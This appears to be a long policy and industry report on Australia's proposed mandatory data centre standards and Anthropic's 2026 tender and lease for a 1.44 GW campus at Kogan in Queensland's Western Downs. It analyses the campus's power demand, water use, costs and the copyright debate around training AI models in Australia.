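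Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, took a hard line with the two objectors in a speech on 5 August. PV Tech's *States will be free to add more rigorous requirements* reports that states could add stricter requirements to the national minimum but not weaken it. Bowen warned directly that the federal government would override any state that joined a "race to the bottom", according to Rintoul's *‘It’s on me’*. He also asked the commission for two rule changes to make data centres pay for the network costs they cause or bring forward, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026).

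On the same day, New South Wales introduced its own bill to make data centres pay for network infrastructure, which would let the state depart from the national rules on pricing and access, according to MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026). The bill fits Bowen's offer to let states go further, but it means that a developer choosing between Sydney and Queensland may face different network charges even after the national standards are in place.

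The position softened three weeks later, when Albanese met the premiers and chief ministers on 26 August at National Cabinet, the forum of Australia's heads of government. Their communique (National Cabinet, 2026) supported "consistent mandatory standards for data centre energy, water and land-use". Its passage on data centres does not contain the word "renewable", which made it easy for David Crisafulli, the premier of Queensland, to agree to the text along with the other leaders.

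Michael West Media's *PM backs down on renewables mandate for data centres* (2026) reported that Queensland and the Northern Territory had forced Albanese to retreat and that he was now open to a more "flexible" approach. Within days Bowen denied that there would be any carve-outs, saying the standards would apply "without exception" and require "100% renewables backed by firming". But Climate Council's *Confirmation on renewable-powered data centres welcome, but risks remain* notes that he also said arguments could be made, case by case, for state-owned fossil fuel assets to supply data centres, which looks very much like an exception.

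The requirement therefore remained federal policy, but the governments that had opposed it may have a way around it. This matters in Queensland, where the state owns much of the coal-fired generation. How far the requirement can be avoided will depend on who judges each case and what a generator has to prove, and neither was settled in August.

### The September consultation and what is still open

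The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet took public comments on the standards from 18 September to 9 October. Its consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), groups the proposed requirements for large data centres under five headings: energy, water, no net costs for consumers and communities, engagement with communities and councils, and skills. Most of this comes from the March expectations, which asked operators to engage with communities but did not mention local government.

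The paper also proposes conditions for training AI models in Australia, including investment in local research and support for writers, artists and journalists. In July Albanese said that using Australian work for training without the artist's control, including over the price, was "theft". An AI company that rented a large data centre only to run its models would presumably be affected mainly by the rules on energy and water. If it also trained models there, it would have to meet the training conditions too. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) says the consultation also covers the safety of the most advanced models.

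Mills (2026) reports in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* that the mandatory standards would start at 30 MW, with a second threshold at 100 MW. New South Wales already treats data centres as a special planning category at 15 MW, half the lower threshold. The thresholds could change, because PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) lists them among the questions for comment. For smaller sites, it will matter whether the government counts computing load or peak demand, since a data centre with 25 MW of computers might well draw more than 30 MW on a hot day. The Western Downs project is far above both thresholds on either measure.

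A larger uncertainty is how the rules will treat projects already under way. Albanese spoke of an obligation for "the next generation of large-scale data centres", but neither his speech nor the communique gives a cut-off date. That phrase plainly excludes a data centre that opened in 2024 and probably includes a campus with a signed lease but no planning approval, though the campus's developer could argue that it made its financial plans under the old rules. Parliament could draw the line at planning approval, grid connection or the start of construction, and each choice would cover a different set of projects. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* (2026) tells developers that they can start planning even though much of the detail is unsettled.

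The legislation is due in early 2027 under the announced timetable. As of December 2026, the March expectations remain the federal standard for new data centres and are still voluntary. Developers seeking finance now have to guess what it will cost to comply with the mandatory version.

### Objections from industry, environmental groups and the opposition

Clean energy companies worry that a data centre can be ready before the wind farm that is supposed to supply it. The Clean Energy Council's *Powering the digital economy* (2026) proposes a "glide path" for such cases. Data centres would rely on certificates at first, and their obligation to take power from new plants would grow as they filled up and the plants were finished. The proposal is sensible because large data centres take years to reach full use. The risk is that if the early certificates came from existing plants, whatever was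 already on the grid would meet the new demand for some years.

Ayres has responded to doubts about whether the industry can manage the requirement by saying that some companies are already doing it. In a speech defending the policy, he cited Microsoft's investment in the Walla Walla Solar Farm and said that almost every state and territory agreed with the federal approach. One solar farm shows that a very rich company can do this once, but it is little evidence that Australia can build enough solar farms.

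The Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, doubts that it can at the current rate. It argues that if wind and solar farms are built more slowly than data centres, the requirement will slow the industry's growth, so governments need to make renewables easier to finance and build. The institute is equally sceptical of the alternative, a boom powered by fossil fuels in northern Australia. This has not happened so far, and the institute thinks it unlikely unless the population shifts and data centres become willing to pay for expensive electricity. It sees a deeper problem in Australia's lack of limits on emissions from electricity. Without them, a rule for data centres can make those customers pay for clean power while everyone else's supply stays the same.

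The federal opposition objects to the preference for renewables itself. In *Albanese and Bowen rolled over renewables-only data centre plan*, Tehan welcomed the August outcome as a defeat for the government and argued that states should be free to choose the energy sources that suit them. Asked by reporters whether the government might give way to Queensland and the Northern Territory, Ayres said Australia must not go "backwards". But Renew Economy, an energy news site, reported that he described the system he wanted as "solar and wind backed by gas and backed by storage". He evidently accepts gas as a backup, and the dispute with Queensland is about whether coal and gas can be a data centre's main supply.

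Environmental groups think the government has already conceded too much. Australian Greens' *PM's data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster* (2026) accuses Albanese of caving in to the fossil fuel industry "at the first hurdle". Hannam's *Massive loophole* (2026) reports that the release of the consultation paper raised new doubts about the government's determination to power data centres with renewables. In response to the August criticism, Bowen said the 100% requirement stands. Until there is a bill, nobody can check whether the exception for state-owned plants is narrow enough for that to be true.

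Toby Walsh, the computer scientist who had criticised the MOU in April, called for at least a halt on new approvals in the meantime, according to Ikonomou in *Anthony Albanese's AI data centre plan faces calls for pause*. The Greens want a moratorium until the standards are ready. The government states in the consultation paper that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment", and considers that investment essential to national security and productivity.

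That is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a short pause. Albanese's reason for acting quickly was that governments lose their bargaining power once companies have built, and this could happen with a developer that gets its approvals before the law takes effect. A moratorium would prevent this but would also hold up developers who already meet the March expectations. The government could avoid most of the problem by announcing now that the standards will apply to any large data centre that has not started construction by a fixed date.

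## How Anthropic went from a tender to its first Australian lease

While the federal government was turning its expectations into a planned law, Anthropic was looking for somewhere to put its computers. The public learned of the search through a series of events in 2026: a Sydney office in March, job advertisements from April to June, a confidential tender in July and a lease in September. The stages overlapped more than these dates suggest, since developers had submitted their first proposals before the press heard about the tender.

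### The office and the hiring

The Sydney office is Anthropic's fourth in the Asia-Pacific region, after Tokyo, Bengaluru and Seoul, and its initial purpose was to support business customers, startups and researchers. In the same March announcement, Anthropic said it also wanted computing capacity in Australia because companies and government agencies there kept asking for it, particularly those required to keep their data in the country. A modest amount of space in partners' existing buildings might have met this demand.

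In April Anthropic was advertising for "transaction principals" to arrange data centre leases in Europe and Australia, according to BeBeez's *Anthropic seeks data center leasing deals in Europe and Australia* (2026), a repost from the trade publication DCD. The new staff would run tenders, negotiate terms and see each deal through to a signed lease. They would also prepare sites for construction, "through a developer or directly", so Anthropic had not ruled out doing some of a developer's work itself. According to the advertisement, they would not be joining an established leasing team.

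By the end of June, Anthropic was hiring in Australia and Japan, which Money.it's *Australia e Giappone saranno i nuovi poli dell'AI globale* (2026) attributes to abundant energy and stable regulation. The Australian jobs included data centre engineering and operations, according to w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026). Anthropic would have no reason to recruit operations staff for a country where it expected only to rent computers from a cloud company, although advertising a job commits it to very little.

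### The tender

In early July, The Australian Financial Review reported that it had obtained confidential tender documents in which Anthropic asked developers for more than 1.4 GW of capacity, with at least 1 GW running by the end of 2027. All public information about the tender's terms comes from that newspaper's reporting. Anthropic declined to comment, and other accounts, such as *Anthropic’s $21.6b Aussie grab* (Switzer, 2026), retell the newspaper's story.

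Anthropic estimated that a project of this size would need US$12 billion to US$15 billion in debt and equity. The tender asked bidders how they would finance the project. The developer would raise the money and Anthropic would pay rent. Switzer's headline gives the upper figure in Australian dollars, A$21.6 billion, but the article is misleading in saying that Anthropic was going to spend it.

That arrangement depends on lenders trusting the tenant, because a developer borrows against the rent it expects to receive. Anthropic acknowledged in the documents that credit agencies rated it below investment grade, meaning they saw a relatively high risk that it would default on its debts. Bidders had to explain how they would get the financing underwritten anyway. w.media reports that, in return, Anthropic was prepared to share the development risk where a bidder had not yet secured a suitable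 site.

The tender had an 11-point checklist. Anthropic asked bidders what land they held and whether they could fit four or more buildings on a site away from homes and schools. It also asked how they had met the energy needs of projects above 300 MW, which was a demanding question because only four data centres in Australia exceed 100 MW.

The newspaper named five invited developers: CDC Data Centres, AirTrunk, NEXTDC, IREN and Stack Infrastructure. Shortlisted bidders attended site meetings in Canberra, and a decision was due within weeks. Switzer adds that Anthropic might split the work between several bidders, with CDC expected to get the largest share.

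Anthropic wanted a gigawatt within 18 months of the newspaper's report, whereas developers usually plan on about two years just to switch on a large data centre. According to Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’*, Belinda Dennett of Data Centres Australia called the reported demand a "significant step-change" but cautioned that the investment might not go ahead. She thought it would depend on firmed energy, grid connections and planning approvals.

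### The lease

Premier David Crisafulli announced the lease in Queensland's parliament on 16 September 2026, saying Anthropic had signed "an historic agreement" earlier that day (*Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*, Reuters report carried by Dunya News, 2026). He had just returned from a trade mission and had met Anthropic in the United States.

Zerra DC was a surprising landlord because it was not among the five developers named in July. *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the company filed its plans with the Western Downs Regional Council only in August. The project closely fits the tender, with 1.44 GW of planned computing load, four buildings, a rural site and a first opening in 2027. Zerra DC may have been a bidder the newspaper did not name, or it may have approached Anthropic separately.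 Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

Oladimeji mentions that Zerra DC earlier secured US$127 million from Tata Capital for a data centre in Navi Mumbai, India. The Queensland campus would cost more than 170 times that amount. One loan is a poor measure of a developer's resources, but the comparison helps explain why Anthropic's rent and Macquarie Capital's backing matter so much to the project.

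Early coverage confused the parties' roles. The Queenslander's *Boom or bust?* (2026), a report from the news agency AAP, describes a deal between Anthropic and the Queensland government to build the data centre, but the agreement is a lease with a private developer. Another AAP report, The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), describes Zerra DC as already spending about A$30 billion, but that figure is the estimated cost of a campus that still lacked planning permission. Andrew Smith, the mayor of Western Downs, stressed the day after the announcement that the project needed approval.

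Anthropic could not be reached for comment on the day. Most of the known terms come from two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. 李's *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？* ("Calling for an AI slowdown while expanding computing power?") gives a fairly full summary of their account. The table combines that summary with the other reports.

| | What is public |
|---|---|
| Parties | Anthropic as tenant, Zerra DC as developer and landlord |
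| Share of the campus | Conflicting reports |
| Length | "Long-term", with no number of years |
| Rent | Nothing |
| Opening | In stages from 2027, according to the developer's plans |
| Conditions | Foreign investment approval. The campus also needs planning permission |
| Electricity | Zerra DC would sign the renewable power contracts and pay for the grid connection |
| Chips | Nothing about who buys them |
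| Macquarie Capital | Backs the project. The form and amount are unknown |

The most important missing detail is how much of the campus Anthropic is leasing. According to Reuters' English report, Anthropic is leasing "a data centre" in a park with four buildings. ServerNews' *Anthropic заключила первое соглашение об аренде ИИ ЦОД в Австралии* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters, describes Anthropic as renting the whole campus, with a capacity of 2.16 GW. That figure is four times the rating of the substation planned for the first building, so it probably refers to the grid connection rather than the computers.

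The four buildings would have equal floor space. If they also had equal computing loads, one building would give Anthropic about 360 MW and all four would give it the full 1.44 GW. Even one would be very large by Australian standards, but it would meet only about a quarter of the demand in the tender.

Macquarie Capital's "backing" for the Queensland project could mean equity, loans or help with raising money from others. On 10 August, Macquarie (2026) announced another deal, Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Its owners are GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management, a different arm of the group from Macquarie Capital. They will provide most of the equity for each project. Theseus will focus initially on the United States and has no announced part in the Queensland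 project.

When Anthropic signed, the deal still needed approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the federal treasurer on whether to approve investments by foreign companies. Mallesons considers the board's timing and transparency a barrier to data centre investment. This review may be one of the few steps where the priority promised in the March expectations would help Anthropic.

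When Queensland paused the planning decision on the project in November, the two companies called it "a complex and significant project" in a joint statement and said they were confident of continuing to work with the state, Constantin reports. The statement confirms that Anthropic was still involved, but it provides none of the details missing from the table.

### What a megawatt costs

The Queensland campus, in Western Downs, looks much more expensive per MW than the project in the tender. The estimates of US$12 billion to US$15 billion for the tender's 1,400 MW work out to about US$8.6 million to US$10.7 million per MW. The top of that range is A$15.4 million at the exchange rate behind the A$21.6 billion figure. The Western Downs campus, at A$32 billion for 1,440 MW, comes to about A$22 million per MW, some 44% more.

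Much of that gap may come from how each side counts megawatts. The 1.44 GW in Queensland is a computing load, whereas the accounts of the tender do not define its 1.4 GW. If Anthropic meant the power supply to the whole site, the comparable Queensland figure is 2.16 GW, and the campus would cost A$14.8 million per MW, slightly less than the tender's upper estimate.

The two totals may also cover different things. The first phase in Queensland includes a battery-backed power system and a large substation as well as the building. The tender's estimate is for the finance a developer would have to raise, and a bidder might reasonably have left out equipment that a network company would own.

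Neither figure is likely to include the chips. ServerNews counted US$517 billion of agreements that Anthropic made over eleven months for 14.8 GW of computing capacity, or about US$35 million per MW. Those deals probably also cover years of electricity and the suppliers' profits, so they overstate the price of the hardware. Still, the Queensland project's A$22 million per MW is only about US$16 million, which would be very cheap for buildings, power equipment and a full set of AI chips. If Anthropic buys the chips itself, as tenants usually do, its spending at the site could exceed the developer's.

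So the gap is not evidence that Zerra DC is expensive, or that costs rose between July and September.

### Why Australia, and what the computers would do

Reuters' sources said the campus would mainly be used for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) rather than training (creating models from large amounts of data). This fits Anthropic's March announcement, which linked local capacity to customers with data residency requirements. Distance matters less than these requirements, because a model usually takes much longer to write an answer than the answer takes to cross the Pacific.

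A 1.44 GW campus is larger than data residency requires. Anthropic says Australia ranks fourth in the world for use of Claude relative to population, but the country's population is small, so the campus would almost certainly serve users in other countries as well. The supply of land and power is therefore a better explanation than local demand. ServerNews notes that both are cheaper and easier to get in Australia than in the crowded markets of the United States and Asia, and AI companies are competing to secure them early. OpenAI had already made a deal for a data centre in Sydney.

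Anthropic also has political reasons to spread its sites. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told the broadcaster ABC that Australia offers land, renewable energy and a stable democracy at a time of regulatory uncertainty and local opposition to data centres in the United States. Residents near Dalby have objected too, so Australia's advantage on local opposition is weaker than it looked.

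In June 2026, US export controls led to a temporary suspension of Australian companies' access to Anthropic's Mythos-tier model, which returned on 1 July, w.media reports. The same could happen with a data centre in Queensland, because the US government decides which models Australian customers may use even if their data stays in Australia.

The lease also drew attention because of its timing. 李 points out that only days earlier, Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, citing fears of misuse. The lease is easier to reconcile with that call if the campus is used for inference, because a company can serve more users without making its models more capable. But many AI chips can do both inference and training, and much of modern training relies on inference, with the model generating attempts at a task and learning from the results. Anthropic could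 later change the campus's reported purpose, unless the lease prevents it.

### The copyright question

Training models in Australia would raise a copyright problem that running them for users mostly avoids. Copyright applies country by country, and training involves copying works. Australia has no broad equivalent of fair use, the doctrine that AI companies rely on in US courts. Its copyright exceptions cover specific purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting, and commercial training would probably not fit them. An AI company can train there on licensed or out-of-copyright works, but a leading model needs far more text than those would easily provide.

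Anthropic has lobbied Australian officials to change copyright law to make AI training easier, according to Reuters, and musicians, media companies and other creators objected. The exact amendment Anthropic wants is unclear. ServerNews writes that the company offered to spend billions of dollars on data centres in exchange for new intellectual property laws. This claim goes further than the April Treasury brief, in which officials *expected* Anthropic to say that its investment was contingent on "clarity". It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's public remark that he had not come to change Australians' minds.

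The government had been consulting on narrower questions. A brief that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote for Amodei's April visit, and later released, lists three: licensing arrangements for AI, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper ways to enforce rights, possibly through a small claims forum. None would create a new copyright exception for AI training. The government took advice on these questions from a copyright and AI reference group that did not include Anthropic.

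In July the government again ruled out the changes Anthropic would need to train its models locally, Capital Brief reported. But on 15 September, the day before the lease, a leaked document from the attorney-general's portfolio reached the Senate. It showed that the government was considering an opt-out, under which rights holders could stop AI companies from training on their work but would lose potential income by doing so. The Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young called the idea a "cop out" and argued that companies should have to ask for consent and offer payment.

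The difference matters most to people with little time or money to protect their rights. Under the existing rule, an AI company has to find the author and get permission. Under an opt-out scheme, authors would have to learn about it and opt out before a company used their work. Jennifer Mills, who chairs the Australian Society of Authors, told AAP that writers earn an average of A$18,000 a year from their writing.

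The case for allowing more training is mainly strategic. USSC's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends that Australia use its land, energy and close alliance with the United States to host training for leading American models. Opposition frontbencher James Paterson has warned that Australia could miss out on the national security benefits if regulation is slow. Toby Walsh, the critic of the MOU, sees "absolutely no benefit" to national security in letting a foreign company train its models there. He also suspects that the companies care less about training in Australia than about setting a precedent for other countries.

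Walsh's suspicion is hard to test, but an OpenAI executive did warn that the company could not invest in Australian training centres under the current copyright settings. Anthropic signed its lease while those settings were still in force, so it did not require a change in the law for every Australian investment, though it may still require one before training models there. The leaked proposal may have made Anthropic more optimistic about the law, but a campus for inference would be useful to it whether or not the law changes.

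### A second site

Anthropic has not announced a second Australian data centre, but it has considered much more capacity than the Queensland campus could supply. Internal New South Wales government emails show that the company was interested in up to 5 GW in that state alone. That is more than three times Australia's entire data centre capacity, according to People Matters' *Anthropic’s 5GW NSW AI data centre plan*. The emails do not describe a project with a site, a developer or a date.

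New South Wales is a plausible place for a second lease. Its Investment Development Authority approved 15 data centre projects in March 2026, according to Mallesons, and the tender allowed for several developers. How much more capacity Anthropic needs depends on how much of the Western Downs project it has leased, which is undisclosed. If it has leased one of the four buildings there, it would need more than 1 GW elsewhere to reach the amount in the tender, but if it has leased all four, it may already have what it asked for in July.

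Anthropic said in April that it was exploring a direct investment in Australian energy, but it has not announced one. Under the reported terms of the lease, Zerra DC would sign the power contracts.

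## The Western Downs site, its power demand and its water use

Zerra DC wants to build its campus on a working cattle property at Kogan, 37 kilometres north-west of Dalby. Wambo Cattle Company owns the land and has consented to the development application, which Zerra DC lodged through a project company called WDDP. w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the planning documents.

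Wambo runs a feedlot there that can fatten up to 24,000 cattle on grain. Whiteman (2026), in *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust*, describes 16,000 cattle at feeding time in October and places the data centre site behind the feedlot. Craze (2026) says in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West* that the campus would replace the feedlot.

The site's main attraction is the nearby power network. The 275- and 330-kilovolt Braemar substation is about 600 metres to the south, and a 275-kilovolt line already crosses the western part of the property. Such lines carry electricity in bulk across the state. Several gas-fired power stations and the coal-fired Kogan Creek station are also nearby. Zerra DC would own the switching stations that connect the campus to the high-voltage lines, reduce the voltage to 33 kilovolts and send the power to the buildings through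 underground cables.

The land is also in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which the planning documents describe as a place for major industry that needs separation from homes and other sensitive uses.

### Buildings, cost and jobs

The application is for four buildings with a computing load of 360 MW each. Each would exceed the capacity of AirTrunk's entire SYD3 campus in western Sydney, which was designed for a little over 320 MW.

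The campus would be built in four stages, one building at a time. Oladimeji reports that each building would have 36,000 square metres of floorspace, which makes 144,000 in total. The application lists about 195,000 square metres of data centre floorspace. The smaller figure may leave out plant rooms or upper floors.

Sean reports that Anthropic signed for stage one and hopes to use it in 2027. If that report is right, its lease covers about 360 MW, a quarter of the campus. That date looks very optimistic now that the planning decision has slipped into 2027. The project team expects the whole campus to take four to six years to build, so work that began in 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033.

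The planning application's economic assessment puts the construction cost at A$14.5 billion before tax, less than half the A$32 billion price. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* describes A$31.9 billion as the reported value of the campus at full build-out. The construction cost is about A$10 million per MW of computing load, which is below the range in Anthropic's tender. The remaining A$17.4 billion might include equipment, financing or the expected market value of a fully leased campus.

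The economic assessment predicts 1,500 direct jobs during construction and 1,400 permanent jobs on site afterwards, plus roughly 2,100 indirect jobs in each phase. In an AAP report carried by The Queenslander, Andrew Smith, the mayor of Western Downs, instead put the figures at more than 2,000 jobs during construction and "1000 jobs or more" afterwards. He said the council could not decide the application based on the number of jobs.

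The figure of 1,400 permanent workers deserves some doubt. Microsoft employs about 200 people at its three operating Australian data centres, though those sites are probably much smaller (Microsoft 2025). Zerra DC's own traffic forecast is also hard to reconcile with the figure. It allows for 86 car and four bus movements a day at the finished campus, which is about 43 cars and two buses, each arriving and leaving once. Even with shifts spread over the week, 1,400 workers would hardly fit into so few vehicles.

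Construction would be far busier, peaking at around 430 vehicle movements a day, more than half of them by heavy vehicles. Zerra DC proposes a temporary village for up to 1,500 workers and a concrete plant on the site.

### What 1.44, 2.16 and 3.24 GW measure

Reports give the project's size as 1.44 GW, 2.16 GW or 3.24 GW. Each figure is 1.5 times the one before it, which makes them easy to mix up.

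The 1.44 GW is the computing load of the four buildings. The main planning, economic and transport documents all use it.

The other two figures appear in an infrastructure report by the engineering firm HDR. The report is part of the same application but describes six buildings. Their computing load would be 2.16 GW, and the site's total demand would be 3.24 gigavolt-amperes (GVA). Engineers rate transformers and cables in volt-amperes because they also have to carry some current that delivers no useful power. One GVA therefore corresponds to at most 1 GW of useful power, and usually a little less.

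HDR's design thus allows 1.5 units of electrical supply for each unit of computing load. The first building's substation has the same ratio, at 540 MVA for 360 MW. Four buildings on that pattern would need 2.16 GVA, which is coincidentally the same number as the computing load of six buildings in GW.

EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) reports that electricity demand from the four-building plan "could potentially reach" 2.16 GW. That is a reasonable upper limit. Howland (2026), in *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval*, gives a maximum demand of 3.24 GW, but that figure is for a six-building campus, and Zerra DC has applied for only four buildings. w.media asked the consultancy Urbis whether the six-building design was a future expansion or an inconsistency. Real Estate Source reports that the planning documents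 identify two further buildings, which suggests an expansion.

| Figure | Buildings | What it measures | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 GW | Four | Computing load | Comparing the project with other data centres |
| 2.16 GW (strictly GVA) | Four | Upper limit on peak demand | Judging what substations and power lines must carry |
| 2.16 GW | Six | Computing load | Discussing a possible expansion |
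| 3.24 GW (strictly GVA) | Six | Upper limit on peak demand | Discussing a possible expansion |

The extra half probably includes cooling on the hottest days, electrical losses, battery charging and some spare capacity to keep the site running when a transformer fails. w.media does not report how HDR divided it. Backup generators would not add to the demand, because they supply power when the grid cannot.

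### Electricity per day and per year

The energy figure in circulation comes from MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026), which reports that the campus could use up to 47 GWh a day. At that level, it would draw an average of 1.96 GW and use about 17.2 TWh a year.

Four buildings with their computers running at full load would use 34.6 GWh a day for computing alone. The 47 GWh figure therefore implies a PUE of about 1.36, which is plausible for an air-cooled site in a hot place. The figure is best read as an upper limit because it is based on every computer always being busy.

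Actual use could be much lower. If the campus used 27% of its connection capacity, the average AEMO found across data centres, it would consume about 5.1 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the data centres on the eastern grid used last year. Anthropic would have good reason to use a larger share, since idle AI chips are expensive. One building at full load would use nearly 12 GWh a day, or 4.3 TWh a year.

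MacroBusiness puts Queensland's consumption at around 170 GWh a day, without naming an official source. On that basis, the finished campus at full load would use 47 GWh a day, or 28% of what the state uses now, slightly more than the "quarter" in the headline. Analysts cited in *"Bowen test:" Giant data centre plan will challenge federal resolve on renewables* (Hannam, 2026) said the campus could take as much as a fifth of the state's grid. Adding the campus's own demand to the state total lowers its share to 22%, so the two claims may differ only in which total they use.

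MacroBusiness's figure of 170 GWh a day for Queensland may be too high. It amounts to 62 TWh a year, more than a third of the roughly 175 TWh that AEMO's figures imply for the whole eastern grid. If Queensland used only 50 TWh a year, the campus's demand would equal 34% of that. A quarter is therefore a fair estimate for four full buildings, and may even be low. It is far too high for the first building alone, whose demand would equal about 7% of MacroBusiness's total.

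Comparisons with homes vary even more. MacroBusiness equates the 47 GWh a day with the use of 1.5 million average households, which implies about 11,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each a year. Sunshine Coast News cites a benchmark of 5,024 kWh a year for a home on the Energex network in south-east Queensland, which would raise the number to 3.4 million homes. Greenpeace said the data centre would use more energy than six million homes. At the Energex benchmark, that is roughly right for the six-building campus drawing 3.24 GW continuously, but far too high for the four buildings in the application.

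### Cooling with air

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a 360 MW building running at full load has to remove about 360 MW of heat. Many data centres do this by evaporating water. Each megawatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1,500 litres, so cooling one Western Downs building entirely this way would take about 13 million litres a day. The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?* gives a maximum of 40 million litres a day for a data centre, so the calculation is in the right range.

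Zerra DC promises "100 per cent air-cooled technology" on its website. In the proposed closed-loop system, a liquid picks up heat inside the building and carries it to equipment outdoors, where fans blow air past the pipes. The cooled liquid flows back inside. Very little escapes, so the system needs little water once it is full.

This cooling method uses more electricity, however. Fans can provide most of the cooling on a cool night, but on a hot afternoon the outside air may be warmer than the liquid needs to be, and the site then has to run compressors, as a household air conditioner does. At full load, each extra 0.1 of PUE would add 144 MW to the campus's average draw, or about 1.3 TWh a year. Generating the extra electricity could also offset some of the water saving, because many coal-fired power stations evaporate water for their own cooling.

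Some cooling systems are a compromise between the two methods. Microsoft's existing Australian data centres, in Sydney and Melbourne, use evaporative cooling but need water for it less than 5% of the year. Summers there are milder than around Dalby, so a similar system at Kogan would probably need water more often. It would still use far less than 13 million litres a day on average. At the hottest times, when the grid is most strained, it would also use less electricity than a system without evaporative cooling. However, it would need the most water during hot, dry weather.

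Arup's *Data Centre Futures* warns that air cooling becomes less effective as servers grow denser, and that AI servers are growing denser quickly. This is mainly a problem inside the building. Operators can pipe liquid to the chips and still release the heat to the outdoor air, and the closed loops in Zerra DC's application would allow that.

### How much water, and from where

According to the application, a finished building would use an estimated 16.5 kilolitres of water a day, including 10.6 kilolitres of drinking quality. Four buildings would use 66 kilolitres a day, about as much as 130 households, based on The Conversation's figures. Craze gives 16.5 kilolitres for the whole data centre, but w.media and Real Estate Source both give it per building, which is also the more cautious reading. w.media also gives an annual figure of 4.8 million litres per building, but its daily figure works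 out to about 6 million litres a year.

The cattle almost certainly drink more than the finished campus would use. Even at only 30 litres a day each, 24,000 cattle would need 720 kilolitres a day, eleven times as much as the campus. The district would save that water only if Wambo did not move the herd elsewhere nearby.

Building the campus would take much more water than running it. Peak construction demand is about 322 kilolitres a day, with perhaps another 200 for dust control. Each building would also need a one-off 26.9 million litres to flush and fill its cooling loop. GHD's *Water considerations for data centre development* explains that closed loops need very pure, demineralised water and that purifying it leaves a waste stream. If the 26.9 million litres is the purified amount, Zerra DC would need a larger volume of untreated water.

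The nearest town water pipes are about 15 kilometres away, and Zerra DC does not intend to rely on them. Its preferred source is rainwater, supplemented by recycled water and an existing dam. That looks realistic for daily operation, since the four roofs, each 36,000 square metres, would have to catch about 170 millimetres of rain a year and Dalby usually gets around 600. The first fill is harder because it would take about 750 millimetres on a building's own roof, more than a normal year's rain, and the builders would need much of it soon after finishing the roof. The dam or trucks would have to supply the rest. Trucking in the entire fill would take about 900 trips per building with a 30,000-litre tanker.

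Liza Balmain, a farmer and spokesperson for Save our Darling Downs, told AAP in September that it was still unclear "exactly where the water is going to come from". She said five good seasons had made people complacent, just as an El Niño, which often brings drought to eastern Australia, was taking hold. In her view, people would have been more willing to slow the project down during the 2019 drought. She also expects a growing population to need more water.

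The application partly answers her first question by naming the water sources. It is weaker on drought, because rain tanks and a farm dam would run low in the same dry years as everyone else's. If construction fell in such a year, Zerra DC would need hundreds of kilolitres a day when its neighbours had none to spare. Her point about population is also fair, because new residents in Dalby would use town water that the site's estimates leave out. AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) reports that the Queensland government named water security among the impacts it wanted to examine when it paused the planning decision.

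### Backup generators, noise and heat

The proposal includes backup generators and battery systems, but AAP does not report the number of generators or their fuel. In most data centres, batteries supply the power for the first seconds or minutes of a power cut while diesel generators start. The generators have to power the cooling system as well as the computers, because a 1 GW data centre would overheat within minutes without cooling, according to The Conversation.

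To back up the entire campus at its peak demand of 2.16 GW, Zerra DC would need about 720 generators of 3 MW each, a common size. If they ran on diesel, they would burn roughly half a million litres an hour. The company may well back up only part of the load, since an operator can pause some AI work or move users' requests to another site. Backup generators normally run only for tests and emergencies, unlike the permanent gas-fired generation that Zerra DC has not ruled out.

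The cooling fans would be a more constant source of noise. A campus planned at Mamre Road in western Sydney would have 936 large air conditioners, and Western Downs would presumably need a comparable number or more. EconoTimes reports that residents have complained about the prospect of construction noise. The industrial zoning should help with both kinds of noise, since it is meant to keep industrial equipment away from homes.

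At full load, the campus would release nearly 2 GW of heat into the air. Averaged over the 725 hectares, that is about 270 watts per square metre, slightly more than the land receives from the sun averaged over day and night. The heat would rise from a small part of the property, so how much it warmed the neighbouring paddocks would depend largely on the wind.

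## Where the electricity would come from and who would pay for it

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor Zerra DC has named a wind farm, solar farm or power station that would supply the campus at Kogan. Both companies have made promises about its power, but some are much firmer than others. The most detailed promises are Anthropic's, which it wrote for customers in the United States.

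### Anthropic's American pledge

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the pledge on 11 February. In the full text, Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, the company undertakes to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause for consumers. It promises to

- pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, including the part that other customers would normally pay, through higher monthly electricity charges;
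- "work to bring net-new power generation online" to match its data centres' needs and, until that happens, estimate and cover the effect of its demand on prices;
- install systems that cut its power use at peak times;
- invest in local communities, for example through jobs and water-efficient cooling.

Anthropic's promise on grid upgrades is firm, but it undertakes only to work towards new generation and sets no date. Whether it had covered price effects would also be hard to check, because someone has to model what electricity would have cost without the data centre, and competent experts can reach quite different answers. Anthropic says it will work with utilities and outside experts, but it does not explain who would settle a disagreement or how the money would reach households. The headline of Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) called the plan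 "short on details".

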